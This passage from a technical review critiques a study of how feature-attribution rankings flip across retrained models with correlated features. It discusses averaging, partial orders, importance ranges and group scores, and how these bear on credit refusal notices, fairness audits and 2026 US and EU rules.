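Contrary to the paper's summary, averaging attributions over 25 or more models does not guarantee a flip rate below 1%. By the formula, the rate with 25 models is that low only if the SNR is at least 0.47. In one of the paper's own simulations, averages of 25 models had flip rates of 3–4%.

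The paper advises users to estimate the SNR from five pilot models, but this estimate has a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. If a pair's true SNR is 0.15, the estimate could easily be 0.6, which would lead the user to average eight models instead of 120.

The normal approximation fits fairly well. On the breast cancer data, a normality test found no clear departure (p > 0.10) for 412 of 435 pairs. Across six data sets, however, the 674 correlated pairs with an SNR below 0.5 had an average flip rate of 18%, compared with a predicted 40%. Caraker and colleagues also cite the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits the error of a normal approximation, as a guarantee for the single-model formula. That guarantee is very weak, because the limit for a single model is never below 0.47.

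### What does the Z-test establish?

To decide whether a pair is stable, Caraker and colleagues train M models and compute

Z = |average gap| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of the gap across the models. Z is thus an estimate of SNR·√M. They call a pair's ranking stable if Z is at least 1.96, and put its flip rate at about 2.5% or less.

That figure applies to averages of M models, not to single models. With M = 25, a Z of 1.96 corresponds to an SNR of 0.39. The ranking from an average of 25 models flips 2.5% of the time, but the ranking from a single model flips 35% of the time. The paper's workflow runs the test on five models and recommends averaging only for pairs that score below 1.96. With five models, that threshold corresponds to an SNR of 0.88 and a single-model flip rate of 19%.

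Keeping the single-model flip rate below 10% requires an SNR of at least 1.28, and therefore a Z of about 1.28·√M, which is 2.9 for five models and 6.4 for 25. With the lower threshold, the test flagged 47 pairs in the breast cancer data, all with flip rates above 10%, but missed roughly 120 others.

The threshold also separates features with equal average scores too often when M is small. With five models, s is a rough estimate, so Z follows a t-distribution instead of a normal one. The 1.96 threshold then separates such features about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

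### Can one model reveal the instability?

Caraker and colleagues propose a screen that requires training only one model instead of several for every pair of features. It compares the share of the model's trees that split on each feature and flags the pair if the difference is not statistically significant.

On the breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 pairs the screen flagged were unstable (94% precision), but it caught only 27% of all unstable pairs. On data sets with many features, such as Ames Housing and Communities and Crime, precision dropped to 48–67%. The workflow relies on single-model attributions if the screen flags nothing, which is unsafe when the screen misses almost three-quarters of the unstable pairs.

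The screen also fails where a single model is most misleading. Suppose two exchangeable features share the splits of 100 one-split trees, with 67 going to one and 33 to the other. This two-to-one ratio is typical of those measured for such trees at ρ = 0.9. The screen's test statistic is then about 5, far above the 1.96 threshold, so the screen labels the pair stable. It cannot tell from one model whether a feature dominates because it matters more or by chance.

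### Can averaging produce a tie?

For exchangeable features, the expected gap is zero, so the SNR is zero and the flip rate is Φ(0) = 1/2 for any number of models. Adding models shrinks the gap between the averages, but almost never to exactly zero.

Caraker and colleagues prove that exchangeable features tie when their attributions are averaged over a balanced ensemble, where every member of a group dominates equally often. Independent training rarely produces such an ensemble. With two features and 25 models, balance is impossible because 25 is odd. The chance of an even split is 11% with 50 models and only 2.5% with 1,000.

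As with single models, the flip rate of one half assumes new data as well as new seeds. On fixed data, averaging over seeds converges on an order that partly reflects chance differences in that sample, so it can make an arbitrary order reproducible. The simulations show signs of this, since DASH reached a stability of 0.995 on fixed data, above the ceiling of 0.990 for features ordered randomly within groups. Part of the order within groups must therefore have repeated from run to run, although the features were exchangeable by design.

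A rule therefore has to define which features are tied. Caraker and colleagues report two features as tied when Z is below 1.96, but failing to detect a difference does not prove that the features are equal. The mean scores of worst perimeter and worst area differ by 0.039. With an SNR of 0.15, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.26. A typical 95% confidence interval from 25 models would run from −0.06 to 0.14, which includes zero but also a difference of 15% of the larger score. With 400 models, Z would be about 3, and the features would no longer count as tied.

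Setting a tolerance avoids this dependence on the number of models. The analyst decides in advance how large a gap is negligible, and reports a tie only if the whole confidence interval lies within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the same pair would need roughly 70 models. The analyst has to choose the tolerance by judgement, because it cannot be derived from the data.

Even the order of the averages can depend on which models are averaged. The impossibility paper ranks worst perimeter above worst area in its average over 50 models, and treats that as the true order. But in the paper on first-mover bias, DASH gives both features the same score, 0.201.

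### Is the simple average optimal?

Caraker and colleagues claim that no unbiased way of combining M models has a lower variance than the simple average, whose variance is σ²/M. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound with a Fisher information of 1/σ² per model, which is the value for a normal distribution. Other estimators can have a lower variance when the scores follow a different distribution. If scores followed a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median would have about half the variance of the mean in a large ensemble. For normal scores, the median needs 57% more models to match the variance of the mean.

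A weaker result holds without the assumption of normality: equal weights give the lowest variance among weighted averages whose weights add up to 1. Both results require independent models with the same distribution. Seed averaging on fixed data meets this condition, but DASH does not, because its third step chooses each model based on those already chosen.

A single corrupted model can also shift the mean score by any amount. Caraker and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the most extreme scores before averaging, or using the median, when some models may be corrupted.

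### Average the explanations or explain the average?

Shapley values of a model's output are linear, so if all models use the same background data, averaging their signed Shapley values gives the same result as averaging their predictions and explaining the averaged model. Importance scores based on prediction error do not have this property. In the earlier example, the permutation importance of x1 was 8 in the model 2·x1 and 0 in 2·x2, an average of 4, but it is 2 in the averaged model x1 + x2.

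In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue for explaining the combined model rather than averaging the explanations of separate models. Their main example is leave-one-covariate-out importance, which compares a model's error with and without a feature. Both errors include an excess caused by imperfect training. Averaging the separate models' predictions reduces this excess, but averaging their importance scores does not.

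For squared error, they derive

error in the combined model's score ≈ (c + (1 − c)/B) × error in the averaged score,

where B is the number of models, c is the correlation between their outputs, and the approximation leaves out sampling error of order 1/√n for n observations. With ten models and c = 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The derivation also needs the squared bias to be the same with and without the removed feature. The proof shows only that a combined model has the same bias as its members, so any difference between the two biases would remain.

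Paillard and colleagues find a similar advantage for SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to prediction error. For permutation importance, they predict from theory that the two strategies will differ little. But that result assumes every combination of feature values can occur. This is false when one feature is an exact copy of another, as the scores of 4 and 2 show.

In their simulations, explaining the combined model gave more accurate scores than averaging the separate models' scores, and it separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging sometimes reduced the variance more but left a larger bias, so a score can be stable and still consistently wrong. The features in the three main simulations had correlations of at most 0.3, so those results provide little evidence about collinearity.

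Their largest real example uses data from 46,382 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. Ten boosted-tree models predicted body mass index from 50 blood proteins, which the researchers had selected from 2,922. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the separate models. It also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat, whereas their scores averaged over the separate models were hard to distinguish from zero. This result is biologically plausible, but the proteins' true importance is unknown.

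Caraker and colleagues argue against explaining a single large ensemble because doing so does not remove the instability. However, they tested a single boosted model with 2,000 trees, not an average of independently trained models, so their test does not count against Paillard and colleagues' proposal. DASH's own signed average is equivalent to explaining such an averaged model, provided that the background data are the same.

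### What does the average describe?

Averaging the attributions of the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 gives both features equal credit. But if an organisation deploys 2·x1, changing x2 has no effect on the model's predictions. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, and may not describe any model it produced.

Caraker and colleagues accept this limitation. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, and they advise anyone debugging that model to report its own Shapley values with a warning about instability. For regulated settings, they recommend recording the deployed model's ranking next to the average.

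An organisation can remove the mismatch by deploying the combined model. The signed average is then an exact explanation of the predictions people receive, and retraining reverses the order of unequal features less often. But every prediction requires running all the models, and exchangeable features still end up in a random order.

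## What can be reported instead of a complete ranking?

Averaging over many models still puts exchangeable features in an arbitrary order. An analyst can instead leave some pairs unranked, report a range of importance for each feature, or score correlated features as a group. The analyst can also remove the collinearity from the inputs before training.

### Comparisons that every good model supports

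Laberge and colleagues use the Rashomon set to decide which comparisons to report. The procedure in Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, explains one case at a time:

1. Choose the largest error a model may have and still count as good.
2. Keep a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in every good model.
3. For each pair of remaining features, report an order only if the same feature has the larger absolute attribution in every good model.

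The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features are left unranked. For linear models, the analyst can calculate it exactly without training more models. As shown earlier, reversing two standardised features whose best coefficients differ by d raises the mean squared error by at least d²(1 − ρ)/2. If the tolerance δ exceeds this minimum, some good model reverses the pair.

For example, suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and x3 is independent of both. The best coefficients are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.5, and the noise variance is 1. For a case one standard deviation above the mean on every feature, the marginal Shapley values equal the coefficients.

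| Extra error allowed (δ) | Comparisons on which all good models agree |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.002 | x1 above x2, and x2 above x3 |
| 0.002 to 0.026 | x1 above x3, and x2 above x3 |
| 0.026 to 0.057 | x1 above x3 |
| More than 0.057 | None |

Allowing error to rise by only 0.2% removes the order of the collinear pair, while the comparisons with x3 hold at much larger tolerances. In the third row, x1 ranks above x3 but x2 has no order relative to either, which a ranked list with ties cannot express.

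There is no rule for choosing the tolerance. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of statements that remain as the tolerance grows, and pick a point where increasing it slightly would change little. On the Adult Income data, they trained 1,000 trees and considered every random forest that averages at least 798 of them. The forests agreed on 54% of the sign and order statements that a single model would provide. For one person, all the forests ranked education first and marital status second, but they disagreed about the order of age, occupation and working hours.

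This partial order may still contain too many comparisons. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so they must be similar. The analysis excluded accurate forests with fewer trees, and some of those could reverse a comparison that the larger forests support.

A partial order can avoid a misleading ranking produced by averaging attributions across models. In a simulation, Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on data in which x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.75 and played identical roles. At a point where the two features had equal values, the average attributions were 3.90 for x1 and 4.65 for x2, which suggests that x2 matters more. But one network, which had the second-lowest test error of the five, ranked x1 higher. The partial order therefore did not rank x1 against x2, but it put both above x3.

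Under a unanimity requirement, one model in 1,000 that ranks two features differently is enough to remove their comparison. Laberge and colleagues defend this requirement because a lower threshold can make the order inconsistent. If 90% of models rank x1 above x2 and 90% rank x2 above x3, as few as 80% may rank x1 above x3. With a 90% threshold, the order would then include the first two comparisons but not the third. Reporting the percentages avoids this problem and preserves more information, but the reader no longer gets a single order.

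### The lowest and highest importance

Fisher and colleagues report a range for each feature, which they call model class reliance. It runs from the lowest to the highest permutation importance the feature has across the models in the Rashomon set.

Suppose x1 and its copy x2 have variance 1, and the good models are b1·x1 + b2·x2 with nonnegative coefficients that add up to 2. The importance of each feature, measured as a rise in mean squared error, then ranges from 0 to 8. A reader can tell from these ranges that a good model may ignore x1 or may ignore x2, but not that every good model uses at least one of them.

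Coefficient ranges can also obscure comparisons on which all good models agree. In the example with three features, with a tolerance of 0.025, the coefficient of x2 ranges from 0.54 to 1.26 and that of x3 from 0.34 to 0.66. The ranges overlap, but every good model still gives x2 the larger coefficient, because no good model combines a low value for x2 with a high one for x3.

Ranges are most useful when the model of interest is secret. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, by examining models that predict the score well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models they examined relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. They left calculating the range for neural networks as an open problem.

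### Adding the uncertainty in the data

The range of a feature's importance across good models also depends on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) resampled a data set of 124 observations 500 times, and the number of good models varied from ten to more than 10,000. In one resample, the importance of a feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model appeared to rely on it.

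Their alternative combines the results of all the resamples:

1. Draw B new data sets from the original rows, with replacement.
2. Find the Rashomon set for each one.
3. In each set, calculate the share of models that give feature j an importance of at most k.
4. Average these shares over the B data sets, and repeat for every value of k.

Each resample has equal weight, however many good models it yields. If feature j has zero importance in 5 of 10 good models from one resample and in 1,000 of 10,000 from another, the average share is 30%, although pooling the models would give a share of only about 10%.

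To estimate an average share to within t with probability 1 − δ, the analyst needs at most

B = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

resamples, where δ is now the chance of a larger error. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738.

In four simulations, intervals from this method contained the true importance in about 95% of comparisons with new data. They also changed less between samples than intervals from model class reliance. In the simulations with noise, the median overlap between samples was 0.69 for this method and less than 0.55 for model class reliance.

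Donnelly and colleagues searched 100 gene-related measurements for predictors of high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells. The gene LINC00486 came first, with a 78.4% probability of having an importance above zero. But their own calculation of model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of resamples, which means that at least one accurate tree in each of those resamples gained nothing from the gene. They therefore overstate the result when they describe the 78.4% probability as strong evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models".

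Collinearity can also distort this probability. Suppose half of the good trees use x1, the other half use its copy x2, and all of them use a weaker feature x3. Then x1 and x2 each have a 50% probability of being important and x3 has a 100% probability, so the weaker feature ranks first.

The data may also lack a relevant feature. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) widens the range of importance to allow for this. It treats a missing feature as dividing people into subgroups, each of which may have a different correct model of the measured features. The analyst has to state how poorly any of those subgroup models could perform on the full data and how much a feature's importance could differ between subgroups.

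In tests on four partly simulated data sets, the widened ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, which was the target. But the tests used the correct values for both assumptions, and an analyst would not know those values.

Donnelly and colleagues also applied the method to 10,459 credit records. The best decision tree was 71% accurate, and an external risk score mattered in every near-optimal tree. When they lowered the required accuracy to 68%, the range of the score's importance included zero. They conclude that other features could easily replace the score. Nobody has identified such a replacement, so the result shows only that the analysis cannot rule this out.

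Finding every good model takes a lot of computation, and the 2023 method was limited to decision trees and linear models, including generalised ones such as logistic regression. A smaller sample of good models may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares importance rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 trees and about 10,000 trees. It uses Kendall correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, with the same range as Spearman. On one data set, the correlation with the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. For 17 data sets, the correlation between the 100-tree and 10,000-tree rankings was at least 0.7.

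### One score for a correlated group

If the data cannot determine how to divide credit between two features, an analyst can report their combined contribution. In the running example, the combined contribution is the same for every model. The table gives the attributions for the third row of the data.

| Model | x1 | x2 | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
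| 2·x2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5·x1 − 3·x2 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

For a global score, the signed attributions must be added case by case before taking absolute values. This gives a group score of 2.67 for all four models. Adding the features' global scores instead gives 10.67 for the last model, because the opposite contributions no longer cancel.

Permutation importance works the same way. Fisher and colleagues define it for sets of features as well as single ones. If the copies have variance 1, shuffling both columns together raises the mean squared error by 8 in all four models.

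*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single features. A group's value equals the sum of its features' Shapley values if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. Otherwise the two can differ. In the earlier example of the model A × B with C as a copy of B, the conditional values of B and C added up to 0.333. Treating B and C as one group gives 0.375, which restores the original tie with A.

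Grouping also reduces computation. The number of terms in the Shapley formula doubles with each additional player, so sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than ten trillion.

#### Who chooses the groups?

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by statistical dependence. They note that there is no gold standard for grouping and that it can help to compare several groupings. In their example, a random forest predicts car insurance claims from 23 features in three groups: personal information, track record and the car. For a single mother of four, personal information raised the predicted risk most. This explanation is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which of the 13 personal features was responsible.

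Grouping by meaning can also separate collinear features. For example, if income is in a personal group and car value is in a car group, and the two are correlated, similar models may shift credit between the groups. Grouping by dependence avoids this, but the analyst must choose a measure and a cutoff. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* uses Kendall correlation and ignores its sign. Miroshnikov and colleagues use a measure based on mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and arrange the features in a tree of progressively larger groups.

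*Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the model itself to group features, giving a joint attribution to those whose contributions do not separate into a sum. This is useful for interactions but does not necessarily help with collinearity. If the method fills in missing features from a fixed baseline, it gives x1 and x2 separate attributions in the model x1 + x2, even when they are copies of each other.

#### When do group totals vary?

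Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if groups of features are independent of each other, each group's marginal and conditional values are equal. Models with similar predictions then must have similar group values. If two models use different near-copies from the same group, their values for that group are close but not identical. For the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 at ρ = 0.9, the group values have a mean squared difference of 0.80, the same as the predictions.

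If the groups themselves are correlated, this guarantee no longer covers marginal values, and two groups can swap ranks just as two features can. The results also depend on the estimation method. In a real example from *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, one group raised a person's predicted probability more than any other group did with one estimator, but lowered it the most with another, which ignored dependence.

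Owen values also score individual features, by first dividing credit among the groups and then dividing each group's share among its members. The members' scores add up to the group's value, but their order remains arbitrary. With marginal values, the Owen values of x1 and x2 in the third row are still 4 and 0 for the model 2·x1, and 0 and 4 for the model 2·x2.

### Changing the inputs

Another approach is to drop one feature from each correlated pair before training. Laberge and colleagues did this when predicting house prices, because they suspected that correlated features would increase disagreement between models. They kept one feature from each pair with a Spearman correlation above 0.55, and 15 features remained after other exclusions.

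That threshold also removes features that are not near-copies. By the earlier formula for removing a feature from a linear model, dropping one at ρ = 0.99 loses only 2% as much accuracy as dropping an independent feature with the same effect, while dropping one at ρ = 0.55 loses about 70% as much.

Even when dropping a feature barely reduces the model's accuracy, the new ranking can be misread. If an analyst removes x2, x1 receives all the credit for the information they share. The ranking is stable because the analyst chose which feature to keep, so it is not evidence that x1 matters more than x2. A report should name the dropped features beside the one that represents them.

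Principal components keep all the information but replace the features with uncorrelated combinations. For two standardised features with a positive correlation, the components are

s = (x1 + x2)/√2

t = (x1 − x2)/√2,

with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The model 2·x1 becomes √2·s + √2·t, and 2·x2 becomes √2·s − √2·t. At ρ = 0.9, the attributions of s and t have standard deviations of 1.95 and 0.45 in both models, so both rank s first.

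The ranking is now of s and t instead of the original features. For perimeter and area, s is easy to interpret as the size of a nucleus. With 30 features, a component usually mixes all of them and may have no simple meaning. Discarding components with little variance can also remove useful information. For example, discarding t would remove the information that a nucleus has a long perimeter for its area, and therefore an irregular outline.

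### Matching the report to the purpose

**Debugging one model** requires that model's own attributions for individual columns. If a data feed starts sending x2 in the wrong units, the model 2·x2 fails and 2·x1 is unaffected. Their group totals were identical before the fault, so those totals can't show which model uses x2. Partial orders and ranges don't help much either, because they describe models that are not in use.

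A researcher who wants to learn about the world should group features that measure the same thing, such as nuclear size, and then compare the groups across many good models and resampled data. A partial order is suitable if a false comparison would do serious harm. A distribution of importance is better for deciding which leads to investigate first, because it shows whether most good models use a feature or only a few do.

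**Choosing variables** requires testing them in combination. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* proposes counting how often each feature appears in near-optimal models. If two features can replace each other, as features 599 and 600 appear to, each may be absent from half of these models even though every model must include one of them. The analyst can detect this by refitting the model without each feature in turn and then without both, since the error rises sharply only when both are missing. The analyst can then keep whichever feature is cheaper or more reliable to measure.

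## What does this mean for credit decisions and fairness audits?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Under the rule's text, as reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

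### How lenders turn attributions into reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on these notices. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If the lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors in the score, and it may not leave out any principal reason.
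- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

The commentary describes two ways to select the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either the average for all applicants or the average for those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

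If a score adds up separate points b_j·x_j for each factor, an applicant's shortfall from the average of all applicants on factor j is b_j(mean_j − x_j). This is the marginal Shapley value with its sign reversed, so ranking factors by Shapley value, most negative first, exactly reproduces one of the commentary's methods. Using applicants near the pass mark as the background data reproduces the other method. Conditional Shapley values are a poor choice here because they can give a nonzero value to a factor the model does not use. Boosted trees have no separate points for each factor, so it is less clear what "substantially similar" means for them.

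The two methods can disagree about the same applicant and the same model:

| | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 36 | 40 |
| Average near the pass mark | 30 | 45 |
| Shortfall from all applicants | 16 | 10 |
| Shortfall from applicants near the pass mark | 10 | 15 |

One method ranks income first and the other ranks credit history first, so Regulation B allows more than one order of reasons even without retraining the model.

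### The simulated loan refusals

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight features. Five were forms of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with a correlation of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 XGBoost models and compared the top reason each model gave for a refusal. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different top reason depending on the model. Salary and bonus swapped most often, for 10.8% of refused applicants. The top two reasons varied between models for 71.8% of refused applicants.

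The 43.2% is probably much higher than the chance that one retraining changes an applicant's top reason. The description suggests that an applicant is counted if any of the 25 models gives a different top reason from the rest. An applicant whose top reason differs from the usual one in only 4% of models would then have a 64% chance of being counted, even though two randomly chosen models would disagree about that applicant only 8% of the time.

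The same paper also reports lower rates. In an example with income and debt-to-income ratio, 20% of reasons changed at ρ = 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. In a separate synthetic credit dataset, where the same two features had a correlation of 0.99, their order flipped in 8% of cases, although the paper's introduction calls their order a coin flip.

A different top reason also doesn't necessarily change the notice. If salary and bonus swap first and second place, a notice with four reasons still lists both. The notice changes only when a feature enters or leaves the list, but the published figures cover only the top reason and the top two.

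Caraker and colleagues report that DASH made the top reason stable for every applicant, with income features tied in 12.3% of cases. But if the average used all 25 models, there was only one set of averaged reasons and no second set to compare it with.

### Do unstable global rankings imply unstable notices?

A notice explains one decision, so it depends on local attributions. Local rankings can be more stable on average than an unstable global ranking. Caraker and colleagues argue that they cannot, but their argument assumes that averaging over cases leaves the gap between two features unchanged, when the gap differs from one applicant to another.

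Suppose half of the trained models are 1.01·x1 + 0.99·x2 and the other half are 0.99·x1 + 1.01·x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Each feature ranks first globally in half of the models. An applicant with x1 = −2 and x2 = −1 gets attributions of −2.02 and −0.99 from the first model and −1.98 and −1.01 from the second, so x1 is the main reason in both. If the features are normal with a correlation of 0.7, the two models order the attributions differently for only about 2% of applicants. A lender therefore has to test the stability of its notices on individual refusals.

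### Must the reasons survive retraining?

The wording of the commentary gives little support to Caraker and colleagues' view that a reason is a compliance risk if it changes with the random seed. The commentary requires reasons that describe the factors "actually considered or scored", which points to the model that made the decision, so the objection that only the deployed model matters is strongest here. If that model is 2·x1, a notice that names x2 is wrong, no matter how often x2 ranks first in other models.

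The case for stability rests on the purpose of adverse action notices. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes one aim as making credit underwriting transparent to applicants. Many applicants will also use the notice to decide what to change before they apply again. Suppose an applicant is one standard deviation below average on both salary (x1) and bonus (x2), and the pass mark is −1. The model 2·x1 gives a score of −2, and the notice lists salary as the reason. The applicant then raises their salary by half a standard deviation, which would lift the score to −1 under the first model. If the lender has since switched to 2·x2, the score is still −2 and the applicant fails again.

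This is a real harm, but Regulation B does not guarantee that acting on a reason will lead to approval. A lender does not even have to tell the applicant in which direction a factor counted. The rule is better read as requiring faithfulness but not stability, though stability is good practice.

Averaging only the explanations can create a legal problem, because the averaged explanation may include a factor that had no weight in the decision. Deploying the averaged model avoids this.

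### Can a notice name a group of features?

Caraker and colleagues suggest a notice stating that income and the debt-to-income ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors". If both substantially lowered the applicant's score, the lender can list both, since the notice has room for about four reasons. If the deployed model gave the ratio no weight, the joint statement is inaccurate.

A group label works better when it is accurate for every member. "Income" is accurate whether the model relied on salary or bonus, and it is about as specific as "length of residence". A group label also suits the Taiwanese credit card data that Caraker and colleagues studied, which includes bills from six consecutive months with correlations of up to 0.95, because an applicant gains little from learning that the fifth month's bill ranked above the sixth's.

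"Income" would not be an adequate label for a group containing income and the debt-to-income ratio. An applicant can lower the ratio by repaying debt without earning more, so the label would hide a separate reason for the decision. "Personal information" would be even vaguer. Whether a label is specific enough depends on what the features mean, so a high correlation between them does not justify a shared label by itself.

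### Is a proxy audit a coin flip?

A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. Caraker and colleagues state a theorem about audits that rank features to find proxies. They claim that if a proxy and another feature are collinear and similarly important, an audit of a single model flags the proxy with probability one half, plus or minus an error term. Two independent audits would then reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

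The probability is one half only if the two features are equally likely to rank first, as exchangeable features are. The theorem's condition is much weaker. For one model, it allows any average gap below 1.96 standard deviations, or an SNR of up to 1.96. By the paper's formula, the less common order appears in 16% of models when the SNR is 1 and in 3% when it is 1.9, so two audits would disagree 27% and 6% of the time, respectively. As noted earlier, the error term's limit for a single model is too loose to rule out much, so it does not make the claim correct.

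The theorem also defines "flagging" as ranking the proxy above one other feature. Auditors usually need to know whether the proxy affects decisions and whether one group fares worse, and they can measure both in the deployed model. Suppose z is a proxy and k is income, each with variance 1, and two groups differ on average by 1 in z and by 0.9 in k.

| Measurement | Model 2·z | Model 2·k |
|---|---|---|
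| Feature that ranks first | z | k |
| Change in score when z rises by 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups' average scores | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The second row differs because the models treat z differently, so auditors of different models who report 2 and 0 are both right. Two auditors of the *same* model would get the same answer. The last row hardly changes because the scores of 2·k are almost as unequal as those of 2·z, but an auditor who looks only at the ranking would clear 2·k. Measuring this inequality requires data on who belongs to which group, which an auditor may not have.

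Caraker and colleagues extend their claim to several protected traits. They calculate that an audit with three unstable proxies has a probability of (1/2)³, or 12.5%, of ranking all three correctly against their rivals. This treats the three results as independent, although they come from one model. Also, if a proxy and its rival are equally important, neither order is correct.

The warning does apply to an audit rule based on rank, such as flagging any proxy among the top three features, if the result is meant to cover future versions of the model. It also applies when auditors have to train a replica because the lender won't give them access to the model.

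### US rules in late 2026

The legal role of such audits has narrowed. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability, meaning liability for practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but on this reading, a finding that a model relies on a postcode, or that its scores differ between groups, does not by itself establish a violation of ECOA.

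The rule took effect on 21 July, but courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act and state laws is unchanged (KPMG, 2026). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey are among the states with strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Lenders therefore still have reason to measure differences between groups.

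Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit. The rule summary in CFPB (2026) lists changes to the provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but none to those on notices of refusal.

Caraker and colleagues also recommend DASH for reports under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. US bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, five weeks before the paper's date. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, including credit models built from boosted trees. It mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as possible ways to validate a model. A bank could compare attributions across retrained models as part of validation, but the guidance does not require this.

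The new guidance is also not binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Supervisors can still act on violations of law, including inaccurate notices. The bulletin also withdraws a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.

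### The EU AI Act

Caraker and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to disclose unstable attributions. They cite Article 13(3)(b)(ii), which is the wrong point. In the official text, published by the European Commission as *Article 13*, that point concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording about risks to health, safety or fundamental rights is in point (iii).

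Point (iii) covers circumstances of use that may lead to such risks. An unstable ranking does not change who gets a loan, so it falls under this point only if relying on the explanation could cause harm, for instance by leading an applicant to contest the wrong factor. Points (iv) and (vii) fit better because, where applicable, they require information that helps explain and interpret the system's output. This information goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and not to the applicant.

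The paper also suggests that a provider whose model has any correlated features may be breaking the law if it does not disclose instability. This claim is too broad, since the loan data discussed earlier had correlated features whose ranking never changed.

The paper's guide to the Act omits the European Commission's *Article 86*, the provision closest to a refused applicant's situation. It gives people the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

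Like Regulation B, this wording refers to a decision already made, which favours faithfulness to the deployed model. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An average over models that were not used in the decision would be a weak basis for a challenge.

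Article 13 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter and has the general start date of 2 August 2026, set by the amended *Article 113*.

Article 86 may not yet help many applicants. The July regulation also applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts the credit models in use today from Article 86 as well, apart from a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Routine retraining with a new seed can change the reasons an applicant receives, but it would be hard to call that a significant change in design.
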